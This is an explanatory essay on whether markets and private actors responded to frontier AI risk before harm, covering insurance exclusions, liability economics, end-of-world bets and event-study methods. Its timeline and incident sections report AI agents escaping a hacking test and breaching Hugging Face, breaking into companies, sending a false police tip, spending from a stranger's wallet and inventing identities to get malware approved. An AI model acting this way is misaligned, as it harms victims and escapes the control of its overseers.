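# Whether Markets and Private Actors Respond to Frontier AI Risks Before Harm Is Observed

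## What counts as a response before harm?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier AI risk is the chance that these models cause serious harm because people misuse them, the models act in ways nobody authorised, or humans lose control of them. Insurers, investors, employers and companies that contract with AI developers would all bear part of the cost, so they have some reason to act before the harm occurs.

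American insurers may have responded to AI risk before harm was observed. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for insurers, introduced optional wording that lets them exclude generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) from general liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for the wording to deal with an "emerging risk". *Insurers expected to introduce GenAI liability exclusions* (Musselwhite, 2025) reports that in December 2025 analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI said insurers were restricting cover "even though there have not been losses yet".

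The analysts were talking about insurance claims, and the wording did come before any known claim. But it came after the first lawsuits. Musselwhite also mentions large lawsuits against model developers over financial loss, personal injury, copyright and discrimination. Most insurers that answered a Verisk survey in late 2024 expected generative AI to produce product liability claims within one or two years. Neither article connects the wording with an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Whether the wording counts as a response before harm therefore depends on which harm is meant.

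### Three kinds of harm

Ordinary AI liability means claims over everyday AI failures such as false statements, copyright infringement or bad advice. The claims are ordinary in how they move through the courts, though some are grave. At least eight American states are suing OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). British Columbia has sued the company over a school shooting, alleging that it failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Insurers know this pattern of an injured party, a defendant and a disputed sum from other products.

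In a severe incident, somebody uses a frontier model to mount a serious attack, or the model itself takes harmful action that nobody authorised. The victims are identifiable, and some company could in principle pay for the loss. The cases so far have caused little loss. In August 2026, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* described a run of attacks by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) and found no reported damage. These attacks belong in this category because of how they came about, and an attack that causes greater losses could come about in the same way.

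Catastrophe is harm on a scale that no company or insurer could pay for: very large numbers of deaths, the collapse of services on which a whole country depends, or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. No such catastrophe has happened. The line between catastrophes and severe incidents is blurred, partly because a single cause, such as a fault in one widely used model, can harm many policyholders at once. Insurers call these correlated losses. Large enough correlated losses could bankrupt insurers without killing anyone, but that would probably still be a severe incident because someone could calculate the total cost.

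An insurer can expect many copyright suits without considering the risk of rogue AI agents. In that case, evidence that it is worried about the suits is not evidence that it is worried about rogue agents, let alone catastrophe.

### When each harm became known

An anticipatory response is a change in price, terms, staffing or investment that someone makes because they expect a harm, before any harm of that kind is publicly known. A reactive response comes after a harm or incident of that kind becomes known. Both definitions apply to each kind of harm separately, so no single date marks the end of the period before AI harm.

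The table sets out the main events in the order in which the public learned of them. Most of the dates from July 2026 onwards come from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The months for the break-ins by Claude, Anthropic's family of models, come from Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Kind |
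| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawsuits over AI output | Under way by December 2025 | On filing | Ordinary AI liability |
| Espionage campaign that used Claude | September 2025 | November 2025 | Severe misuse |
| Capability results for Claude Mythos Preview | No incident | April 2026 | Warning only |
| Ransomware attack that Sysdig attributed to an AI agent | Late June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Severe misuse |
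| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents | From 9 July 2026 | 16 July 2026; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Unauthorised action |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April to July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Unauthorised action |
| A Meta model hacks another company | Before August 2026 | 5 August 2026 | Unauthorised action |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May 2026 | 18 September 2026 | Unauthorised action |
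| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | 24 September 2026 | Unauthorised action |
| Claude model sends a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Unauthorised action |
| OpenAI model spends from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June 2026 | October 2026 | Unauthorised action |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 invents identities to get malware approved | Summer 2026 | 23 October 2026 | Unauthorised action |

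Ordinary AI liability had already caused harm by the time Verisk's wording took effect. Severe misuse had done so by November 2025, when Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude to do much of their hacking. The ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig described on 1 July in *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) was also misuse. The agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of attack code and in one case corrected a failed step within 31 seconds, but a human chose the victim and set up the servers, as Clark told CyberScoop for *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*.

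The public learned that the Hugging Face breach was a frontier AI harm five days after it was disclosed. Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems over a weekend. It did not yet know which model had powered the agent, so a reader that day could reasonably have assumed that a criminal was using a better tool. On 21 July OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had got out of a closed test of their hacking skills. From then on the public knew that a frontier model had attacked an outside company without being instructed to, so any insurer that rewrote its terms over rogue agents after that date was reacting to harm that had already been observed.

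The Mythos Preview results are hard to classify. They showed the public that a model had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and nobody had been hurt. If an investor sold shares on the news, the sale would look anticipatory, because the investor feared attacks that had not happened (a later section covers share price movements). On a stricter reading, the sale was reactive, because the espionage campaign had already made AI-assisted hacking public knowledge five months earlier. More responses count as anticipatory when harms are divided into narrower categories, so anyone who claims that markets moved early should say how narrow their categories are.

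No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so every change a company makes today comes before one. Timing alone therefore can't show that the change was a response to catastrophic risk. The evidence must also meet the second part of the definition by showing that the company acted because it expected a catastrophe.

### Who knew, and when

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the OpenAI agent's entry into the Medicare portal public 98 days after it happened, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. Google disclosed its case about four months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* inquired. Sysdig, a security firm, and Hugging Face, a victim, had each found the attack themselves, and they published within days. In the two slower cases, the evidence was largely in the developers' own test records.

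Before a harm is disclosed, people inside a company can already be acting on it. If an AI developer's lawyers rewrote a supplier contract in August because of an undisclosed break-in they had traced to June, an outsider would think the firm was preparing for something without precedent and call the change anticipatory, when it was a response to a harm that had already happened. Prices in public markets mostly can't reflect a harm until it is disclosed, so a study of share prices needs the disclosure date, while a study of a developer's own contracts or hiring needs the date the developer found out.

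That second date can itself be late. In October OpenAI published four cases from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, which drew on coverage in *Fortune*. The company's log then held 19 incidents, most from May or June, which it had identified or published months later. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs. Insiders learned of incidents before the public did, but the gap was shorter than the event dates suggest.

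It is uncertain how much remains undisclosed. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly reported 27 such incidents, and that it missed or ignored warnings for six weeks before the attack. No court has ruled on these allegations, and the 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports rather than confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI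 lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The suit also makes the categories slightly harder to separate. It seeks penalties and repayment in an ordinary court for an unauthorised action by an AI system. An insurer that refuses in 2027 to cover an AI developer's legal costs could be reacting to the agents, to the lawsuit over them, or to the older suits about chatbots.

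### One change in wording, several answers

Verisk's exclusion is largely reactive for ordinary AI liability. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* reports that a jump in AI-related lawsuits alerted insurers to the risk, and that the new clauses followed. For unauthorised action by AI agents, the exclusion's timing is consistent with an anticipatory response, since it took effect half a year before the Hugging Face breach.

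A measure that comes before a harm is not necessarily a response to the risk of that harm. Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI and the law* describes the Sysdig attack, explains why insurers should worry about a cheap attack that a machine can repeat against thousands of targets, and then observes that the market "had already begun to respond" through the January exclusions. The exclusions did come first, but they apply to general liability insurance, which mainly pays when a business injures other people or damages their property. The victim in the Sysdig case lost its own database, and by the paper's account that loss falls under first-party cover, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. Businesses usually look to cyber insurance for that cover, and clauses that would exclude an autonomous attack were still not in wide use there in December 2026, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes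 Rogue* (2026). The January exclusions would have had little effect on cover for the attack, so they are weak evidence that insurers saw such attacks coming.

It is also uncertain whether any response had taken place. Verisk's wording is optional, and in July 2026 it was still unclear how many insurers would use it; that would become clear only as policies came up for renewal, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

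Cyber insurers present the opposite case. By late August MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing how their policies treat autonomous agents, and Reuters tied the review to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A legal advice article on Mondaq drew on the Hugging Face breach to urge insurers to ask which named human answers for each autonomous system, and warned that companies with poor answers might face exclusions or much higher premiums. These responses to rogue agents were reactive. But some executives told Reuters that parts of the industry were also discussing exclusions for a single model or platform that contributes to losses at many organisations at once. None of the incidents in the table caused losses of that kind, so this part of the review was anticipatory.

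### Prices and amounts

Besides the wording of a policy, a response can appear in its premium, which is the price the customer pays for cover, or in its limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. Munich Re's cover for errors by AI models, for instance, has limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Specialist insurers, who have a commercial interest in selling cover, put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

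A bond yield is the annual return a bond offers at its current price, and it falls when the price rises. For example, a bond that repays $100 in a year yields about 5.3% if it costs $95 and about 3.1% if it costs $97. Traders measure changes in yields in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. A share price is what investors will pay today for a small part of a company, and it depends mainly on the profits they expect the company to make.

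## Why might private actors respond early, or fail to?

Companies can have a financial reason to respond to a risk before it hurts anyone. A business that faces a 1% annual chance of a $100 million claim has an expected liability of $1 million a year, so it could justify spending up to $500,000 a year on a safeguard that halves the chance. It could also buy insurance, or sign a contract only if its AI supplier agrees to share the loss.

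Concern for its reputation gives a company a reason to act even where no court would make it pay damages. A bank whose AI agent sends money to the wrong accounts can refund every customer and still lose many of them.

Insurers also dislike odds they can't estimate, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose an insurer promises to pay up to $10 million. If it knows the chance of a full claim is 1%, the expected cost is $100,000. If it knows only that the chance is between 0.1% and 5%, the expected cost could be anything from $10,000 to $500,000. A cautious insurer will then charge a price near the top of that range or refuse to sell the policy. Insurers can therefore respond early to a risk because they know little about it, even if they don't believe it is high.

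Private actors may also respond early because they have inside information. A developer's staff can learn of an incident before the public does, as happened at OpenAI, and some may resign over it.

These incentives work best for moderate losses that fall on the company itself. They weaken as the possible harm grows, and a real risk can exist without affecting any price or contract.

### Harm larger than the company

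A company can't pay out more than it has, and limited liability generally protects its shareholders' other property from its creditors. If an AI developer is worth $50 billion and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer would be bankrupt after paying $50 billion, so its expected liability is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year. The other $950 million in expected annual harm falls on the victims and anyone who helps them.

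Shareholders would barely notice such a risk. Suppose the developer is worth $50 billion because investors expect $5 billion a year in profit and want a 10% return. An extra 0.1% chance each year of losing everything would lower its value by about 1%.

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) models how such a party behaves. (Summers in 1983 and Landes and Posner in 1984 had also analysed the effects of insolvency, according to Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*.) Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and L the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Suppose the company must pay for any accident it causes but has assets y, which are smaller than L. If it cares only about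 its average outcome, it minimises x + p(x)y. It therefore spends too little on care, and if its assets are small enough, it spends nothing. A company that can't cover the full loss may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

The size of the response also depends on the legal rule, and the same danger can produce a visible response in one legal system and none in another. Suppose a safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve the AI developer's risk and prevent $500 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The safeguard would reduce the developer's expected liability only from $50 million to $25 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Under a negligence rule,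 a company pays only if it failed to take proper care. If courts accepted the safeguard as proper care, buying it would remove the whole $50 million of expected liability, so the developer would buy it.

Limited assets also weaken the demand for insurance. In another of Shavell's examples, a person with $30,000 could owe $100,000. If they buy full cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. For the AI developer, that share would be 95%. Shavell shows that a risk-averse party buys no liability insurance if its assets are below a certain level, even when the premium is no higher than the expected claims. So an AI developer that buys little cover may still think the risk is large.

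Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can reduce risk but may also undesirably keep some parties with few assets out of an activity. Compulsory insurance works better when insurers can see how careful their customers are. An insurer can easily check that a plant has installed a safety device, but it may not know how well the plant trains its operators. Where the law requires insurance, buying it is poor evidence of what the buyer believes about the risk.

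### Harm to outsiders

Even a company that could afford the damages may never have to pay them. Contracts divide losses between the parties that sign them. A software company and an AI developer can agree which of them pays if a coding agent breaks the software company's product. But if a criminal uses the same agent to steal $10 each from 100 million strangers, the total loss is $1 billion, yet hardly anyone will sue, and those who do may struggle to prove which model the criminal used. Neither company has much reason to mention these victims in the contract, so a researcher who reads it will find no sign of the risk to them.

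Negligence law leaves a similar gap because a company that takes proper care owes nothing for the harm it still causes. Shavell notes that the company may therefore do too much of a risky activity, even if it could pay for the harm in full.

The gap between private and public interests is widest for extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much consumption a benevolent social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who cares about everyone's welfare, would give up to remove the risk of extinction from AI. In one set of calculations, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption even when the long-run risk seems almost negligible, particularly if the planner is patient and AI makes the economy grow fast. No company can collect that sum from everyone who would benefit from its caution, so a company could spend far less on safety than the planner would want even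 if they agreed on the risk.

### Losses that fall together

Insurers respond to how likely losses are to happen together, as well as to how likely each one is. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a limit of $10 million and a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. Its expected claims are $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, about ten arrive in a typical year and more than 20 arrive in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer with $200 million could nearly always pay.

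Now suppose all 1,000 customers rely on the same AI model and a single fault would hit them all. Expected claims are still $100 million a year, but there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $10 billion. If the fault occurred, the insurer with $200 million could pay only 2% of its customers' claims.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $10 million, and each has a 1% chance of a claim. If one event could trigger every policy at once, the insurer would need $10 billion to pay in full. Investors want a return for keeping that money available. At 5% a year, this costs $500 million, or $500,000 per policy. If the claims were independent and the insurer held $200 million, the cost would be $10,000 per policy. After adding the expected claim of $100,000, the insurer would have to charge about $600,000 for the shared risk and $110,000 for the independent one. Insurers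 call the part of the premium above the expected loss the loading. Someone who saw only the $600,000 price might conclude that the chance of a claim was 6%, when it was 1% and the rest was loading. If customers won't pay $600,000, the insurer will probably exclude the risk, and then there is no price to study.

But an insurer also has limited liability, which gives it a reason to charge too little. With $200 million in capital, it could sell all 1,000 policies cheaply, keep the premiums in 99 years out of 100 and go bankrupt in the other. Its owners would expect to lose $2 million a year (1% of $200 million), while expected claims would be $100 million a year. Capital rules exist partly to prevent this. Cheap cover for a shared AI failure could therefore mean that the insurer thinks the failure is unlikely, that it has overlooked the connection between its customers, or that it expects somebody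 else to bear most of the loss.

Insurers also take longer to discover mistakes about shared risks. If 1,000 independent policies each had a 1% chance of a claim each year, a year without any claims would be almost impossible, so after such a year an insurer would know its estimate was too high. If the losses all came together, the insurer would have about a 90% chance of seeing no claims for ten years, so it could learn very little from a clean record.

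### Payments that nobody can collect

Human extinction would leave no policyholder to make a claim and no insurer to pay it. An asset that pays only after extinction is therefore worth nothing to its holder, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) models the price of any asset as the expected value of M × Y, where Y is the asset's payment and M is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of consumption at a future date in a given state of the world. M is normally above zero because people can always use more money. It is zero after extinction, and could also be zero if AI made everything so plentiful that nobody needed money.

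Suppose one asset pays $100 in 2040 and another pays the same amount then only if a certain company still exists. The company has a 50% chance of lasting that long if humanity does. Ignoring interest and other risks, the assets are worth $100 and $50 when there is no chance of extinction. With a 10% chance of extinction before 2040, they are worth $90 and $45. Both prices fall by 10%, so the first asset still costs twice as much as the second. Comparing the prices of assets that pay on the same date therefore can't reveal the probability of extinction.

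Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that fear of extinction should raise interest rates, and so lower today's price of future payments, because it gives people less reason to save (tested in a later section). Fear of a disaster that people would survive can instead make a safe bond more valuable, because people who had lost most of their income would value a safe payment more than usual.

### Should people who expect catastrophe bet on it?

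The economist Tyler Cowen thinks missing payoffs are a poor excuse for not betting against the market. Many members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, worry about AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), Cowen challenged effective altruists to consider shorting the market, or betting that prices will fall. He had never heard one say that they would study finance and look for a feasible way to do it. He added that market prices "basically offer zero support" for predictions of doom.

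People who worry about AI but don't bet on a catastrophe in financial markets may be inconsistent, badly informed about finance, or less worried than they sound, but none of these explanations would make AI safer. Market prices could carry information about the danger if traders who foresaw a catastrophe could profit from it.

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay off only if markets fall sharply, and keeping the rest of the portfolio in ordinary investments. A put gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. If a share index stands at 100, a put with a fixed price of 70 pays nothing after a small fall and pays 30 if the index drops to 40. Cowen expects that in most bad AI scenarios, great alarm would set in long before everyone dies, and the owner could then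 sell the puts at a profit. If the alarm never comes, the owner has bought insurance they didn't need.

That post answers the writer Tom Chivers, who had objected to shorting the market. He thinks AI will most likely make the economy boom, in which case a short position would lose money, and he sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone, in which case the position would be pointless. In a related reply in Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias writes that the investment advice he has heard from people who worry about AI safety is mostly optimistic about share prices, such as buying Nvidia or taking a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in its stock.

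Fear of AI could push up the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who believe a sudden advance in AI would raise total output by 50% but cut their own consumption by 25%. They buy AI shares because these would pay most when they became poorer. In the model, a 1% chance of such an advance in each period roughly doubles the price-dividend ratio of AI shares relative to other shares. A higher chance of extinction narrows this gap, because investors who die can't benefit from the shares. An AI system generated all of the paper except the preface, in which Chen reports minor mathematical errors and a flaw in a different result. The model is therefore evidence that the effect is possible, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

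Cowen replies that betting on rising prices is too easy a test of belief, because shares usually earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about AI. His objection is fair for someone who merely owns Nvidia, but Yglesias also knows people worried about AI who recommend call options that pay only if share indexes rise steeply. Buyers of those options lose their whole stake if the boom doesn't come, so they are taking a real risk on their belief that AI will be powerful, though the bet doesn't test whether they are right about the danger.

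Other critics say that an AI takeover would come too suddenly for anyone to profit from betting on it. Cowen replies in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that these critics must then expect that years of further evidence and argument will persuade no more investors. He asks why anyone should hold a view so firmly if nothing that happens will win others over. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he says that growing problems such as cyber incidents would alert other people too, including investors. He adds that someone who bought put options out of savings and then died suddenly would have lived no worse in the meantime.

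But the critics' argument can hold even if evidence persuades thousands of people. A put option pays off only if enough investors change their minds, or enough companies lose money, for prices to fall a long way before it expires. Its owner then needs time to spend the gain. A professional trader has even less reason to take the bet, because they could also lose their job if they are wrong.

The value of a put as protection against an AI catastrophe depends heavily on whether the market crashes before the catastrophe. As a rough example, suppose the put costs $0.50 a year, of which $0.30 covers the expected payout from ordinary crashes and $0.20 is the seller's loading. Someone believes there is also a 2% annual chance of an AI catastrophe. If a crash to 40 always comes first, the put's extra expected payout is 2% of $30, or $0.60, well above the loading. If only a quarter of catastrophes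 give that much warning, the extra payout is $0.15, which doesn't cover the loading. The buyer might still want the put as insurance, just as people buy home insurance that costs more than it pays on average, but declining it would also be consistent with believing in the risk.

Cowen's argument is therefore stronger against people who expect a series of worsening and expensive incidents than against those who expect no warning. He is also right that uncertainty about the date doesn't rule out the trade, since an investor can buy a new short-dated put each year, though the cost adds up if the wait is long.

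### Bets paid in advance

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the one who doubts it pays first. *Betting on bad futures* explains this method, which the economist Garett Jones described in 2012. In its simplest form, Alice thinks the world will end in a year and Bob doesn't. Bob pays Alice today, and she has the year to enjoy the money. If the world survives, she pays him back more than she received.

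The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human values hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. If either man dies first, his heirs take over the bet, though Yudkowsky's main heir has to pay only if the inheritance from him is more than $200.

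The two-to-one payment implies less than a 50% chance of doom, because Caplan's money could have earned interest over the 13 years. If he could have earned 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would have grown to about $129. He would then break even on the bet if the chance of being paid $200 was about 65%, which leaves a 35% chance of doom. At 5.5% a year his money would have doubled, and he would need to be certain of being paid to break even. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from a loan, and another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky might not repay.

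The bet isn't good evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs either. He explained below the post that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He had therefore jokingly asked to bet Caplan that the world would end, so that Caplan's luck would favor survival. He said the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the odds.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet. Caplan has paid Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500 after inflation if the world survives to the same date. Caplan's money would double in less than four years, a return of at least 19% a year, so Colburn is accepting far worse terms than Yudkowsky did. This is a somewhat clearer sign of belief, although the sum is small. Caplan adds that people who expect doom should borrow heavily and enjoy their last years. Few of them could, because lenders rarely give large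 unsecured loans that fall due many years later. A borrower who is wrong about the date also has to live with the debt.

### What prediction markets can reveal

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If the event is human extinction by 2040, nobody could collect the payout, so even a trader who thinks extinction is 30% likely has no reason to hold the contract to the end. An outsider therefore couldn't infer anything about the risk from a price near zero.

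The price of a bet on human extinction may stay above zero even if traders are sure that humanity will survive. If "yes" costs 3 cents, a trader could buy "no" for 97 cents and receive $1 in 2040. Over ten years, that is a return of only about 0.3% a year. Traders have better uses for their money, so they may leave the price where it is.

Market prices are more informative about events that leave people alive to settle the contracts, such as whether an AI-assisted attack will cause $10 billion in damage before a certain date. Even then, *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) cautions that the price of a simple yes-or-no contract doesn't normally equal the event's probability. One reason is that investors value a payout more when they are poorer. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of happening and would leave traders so much poorer that an extra dollar would be worth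 twice as much to them as usual. A contract that pays $1 if the attack happens would then cost about 9.5 cents. A contract on something unrelated to anyone's wealth, such as whether the number of sunspots will be odd or even, doesn't have this problem.

The choice of event also limits what we can learn from a bet. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet about whether AI will transform the world economy by the end of 2044. Caplan judges whether the conditions are plausibly met, so both men can expect to see the result and agree on it. Karnofsky expects dramatic change but hasn't decided whether it will be good or bad. Because an economic boom could win him the money, a win wouldn't by itself show that people who feared a catastrophe were right.

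## How can a response to AI risk be told from other changes?

Share prices, insurance policies and job advertisements change constantly, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Anyone who claims that a change was a response to AI risk has to show that it was unusual and that no other cause explains it better.

### Event studies

An event study tests whether a price moved unusually around dated news. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual method. The researcher looks at a period before the news, such as the previous 120 or 250 trading days, and estimates how the share normally moves with the market:

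expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. The unusual movement, called the abnormal return, is the actual return minus the expected return.

Suppose an AI company's share has an α of zero and a β of 1.25. A newspaper reports that the company's model has escaped from a test, and the market falls 0.8% that day. The share would normally fall 1% with the market, but it falls 4%, so the unusual movement is minus 3%.

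Some shares move that much every week, so the researcher repeats the calculation for placebo dates, which are days without such news. If the unusual movement was minus 3% or worse on only 5 of 250 placebo dates (2%), the fall stands out. If it was that bad on 40 of them (16%), the news may have had no effect. A researcher who would also have treated a 3% rise as evidence of an effect must count placebo dates with rises of 3% or more too. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* (Gelbach, Helland and Klick, 2013) proposes a test of this kind for cases with one company and one date, where it finds that the standard test performs poorly, both raising false alarms and missing real effects.

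When there are many news dates, the researcher can draw sets of placebo dates at random. Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 such sets for their study of bond yields around model releases. Each set had the same number of dates in each year as there were actual releases.

The researcher must also choose a window, the period over which to measure the movement. Many studies use the day of the news and the day after, since a company may make an announcement after the market closes. A longer window catches news that leaked early, but it also includes more unrelated news. If a share's unusual movements are typically 2% a day, they are typically about 8% over 16 trading days, so a fall of 3% wouldn't stand out. MacKinlay calculates that a study of 50 companies would detect a true effect of 1% about 94% of the time with daily prices and 12% of the time with monthly prices. But Casini and McCloskey (2024),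 in *Identification, Estimation and Inference in High-Frequency Event Study Regressions*, show that even a window of 30 minutes around a central bank announcement isn't enough by itself to prove that the news caused the movement.

A typical false positive arises when someone notices a fall in a share price and then looks for a headline to explain it. AI companies are in the news almost every day, so there will almost always be one. Testing many headlines also produces false positives. If a researcher tests 20 reports about AI danger, and each has a 2% chance of coinciding with a large fall by luck, the chance that at least one will seem to have moved the price is about one in three.

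Event studies also miss real responses. The previous section estimated that an extra 0.1% annual chance of ruin would lower an AI developer's value by about 1%. By MacKinlay's figures, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect a 1% effect only 8% of the time if it used one share whose unusual movements typically measure 2%. The detection rate rises to 99% with 20 companies and a 2% effect, but this assumes that the companies' unusual movements are unrelated, and AI shares tend to move together. MacKinlay adds that event studies have been less useful when investors partly expected the event or when its date is unclear. An event study could not test for a fear of AI that grew slowly over three years, because there would be no specific date to examine.

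Fear of a catastrophe would be even harder to detect in share prices, because a catastrophe threatens nearly every company. If that fear lowered all share prices by 3%, a share with a β of 1 would show no unusual movement. EventStudyTools' *Stock Market Responses to Economy-Wide Events* explains that the market index then includes the effect that the researcher wants to measure. Researchers can use a foreign index instead, but this would fail if investors everywhere feared the same catastrophe.

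Even a clear result shows only what investors expect an event to cost, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out in its discussion of data breaches. Breaches that nobody announces are also missing from the sample. The method also needs publicly traded shares. Anthropic was still planning its stock market listing in September 2026, according to Baystreet.ca's *Why Cybersecurity Stocks Soared, AI Soured*, so researchers studying earlier news about the company have to use the shares of its suppliers, investors and competitors.

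### Comparing exposed and unexposed companies

A researcher can also check whether share prices moved most at the companies with the most to lose. If shares in companies that rely on AI agents fall 4% after a report of a rogue agent, and shares in similar companies without agents fall 1%, the three-percentage-point difference excludes anything that affected both groups equally.

Comparing groups of companies doesn't remove the effect of other news that affected only one group. *Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a lunar eclipse on 21 January 2019. A standard test found that companies which invested heavily had significantly lower returns that day. The same test found a significant link between investment and returns on 49% of all trading days in 2019, compared with the roughly 5% expected if there were no real link. Similar companies react alike to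 routine news, but the standard test counts their returns as independent evidence. The paper recommends running the same comparison on earlier days (it used 199) and checking whether the event day stands out, which the day of the eclipse does not.

What a study can show also depends on how it measures exposure to AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks American companies by how exposed their shares had been to AI over the previous 13 weeks. The most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed around major model releases, and the gap was larger around 29 releases from leading developers than around 36 releases from others. Investors were responding to frontier AI, but apparently because they expected profit. To study responses to danger, a researcher would need to rank companies by how much they could lose, using a measure such as how many of their systems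 an AI agent can reach.

### Reading policies and company filings

Insurance policies and annual reports show what companies chose to write down and when. Researchers collect documents from several years, write rules for sorting the passages, and have at least two people apply the rules separately. For an insurance exclusion, they would need to record which harm it names, which type of policy it changes, and whether it is mandatory or optional for insurers.

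Companies can mention AI risk more often for reasons other than concern about dangerous AI. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports that American public companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. When the researchers read 444 sentences from 50 companies' 2024 reports, they found mostly legal and competitive risks, such as the cost of complying with new rules or of falling behind rivals, along with some mentions of cyberattacks and fraud. They found no mentions of dangerous AI capabilities. Those reports predate the incidents of 2026, so later ones may differ.

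The typical false positive is boilerplate, standard language that carries no information about the company. If a law firm gives 200 clients the same sentence about AI, a keyword count rises by 200, though only the law firm has made a judgment. Under the coding instructions in *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a statement is boilerplate if it would fit any other company that mentions adopting AI equally well. Its examples include "AI poses risks to our business that we continue to monitor."

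Coders usually agree on whether a passage mentions an AI risk, but they agree less often on which one. *Unmitigated?* (2026) used a language model to sort passages from the documents of the world's largest companies into 24 types of AI risk. The model's agreement with human coders on whether a passage mentioned any risk scored between 0.64 and 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model's labels for which risks a passage mentioned overlapped with a person's by 51% to 76% on average, while two people's labels overlapped by 48% to 64%. A small rise in mentions of loss of control could therefore come from inconsistent coding rather than a change in what companies wrote.

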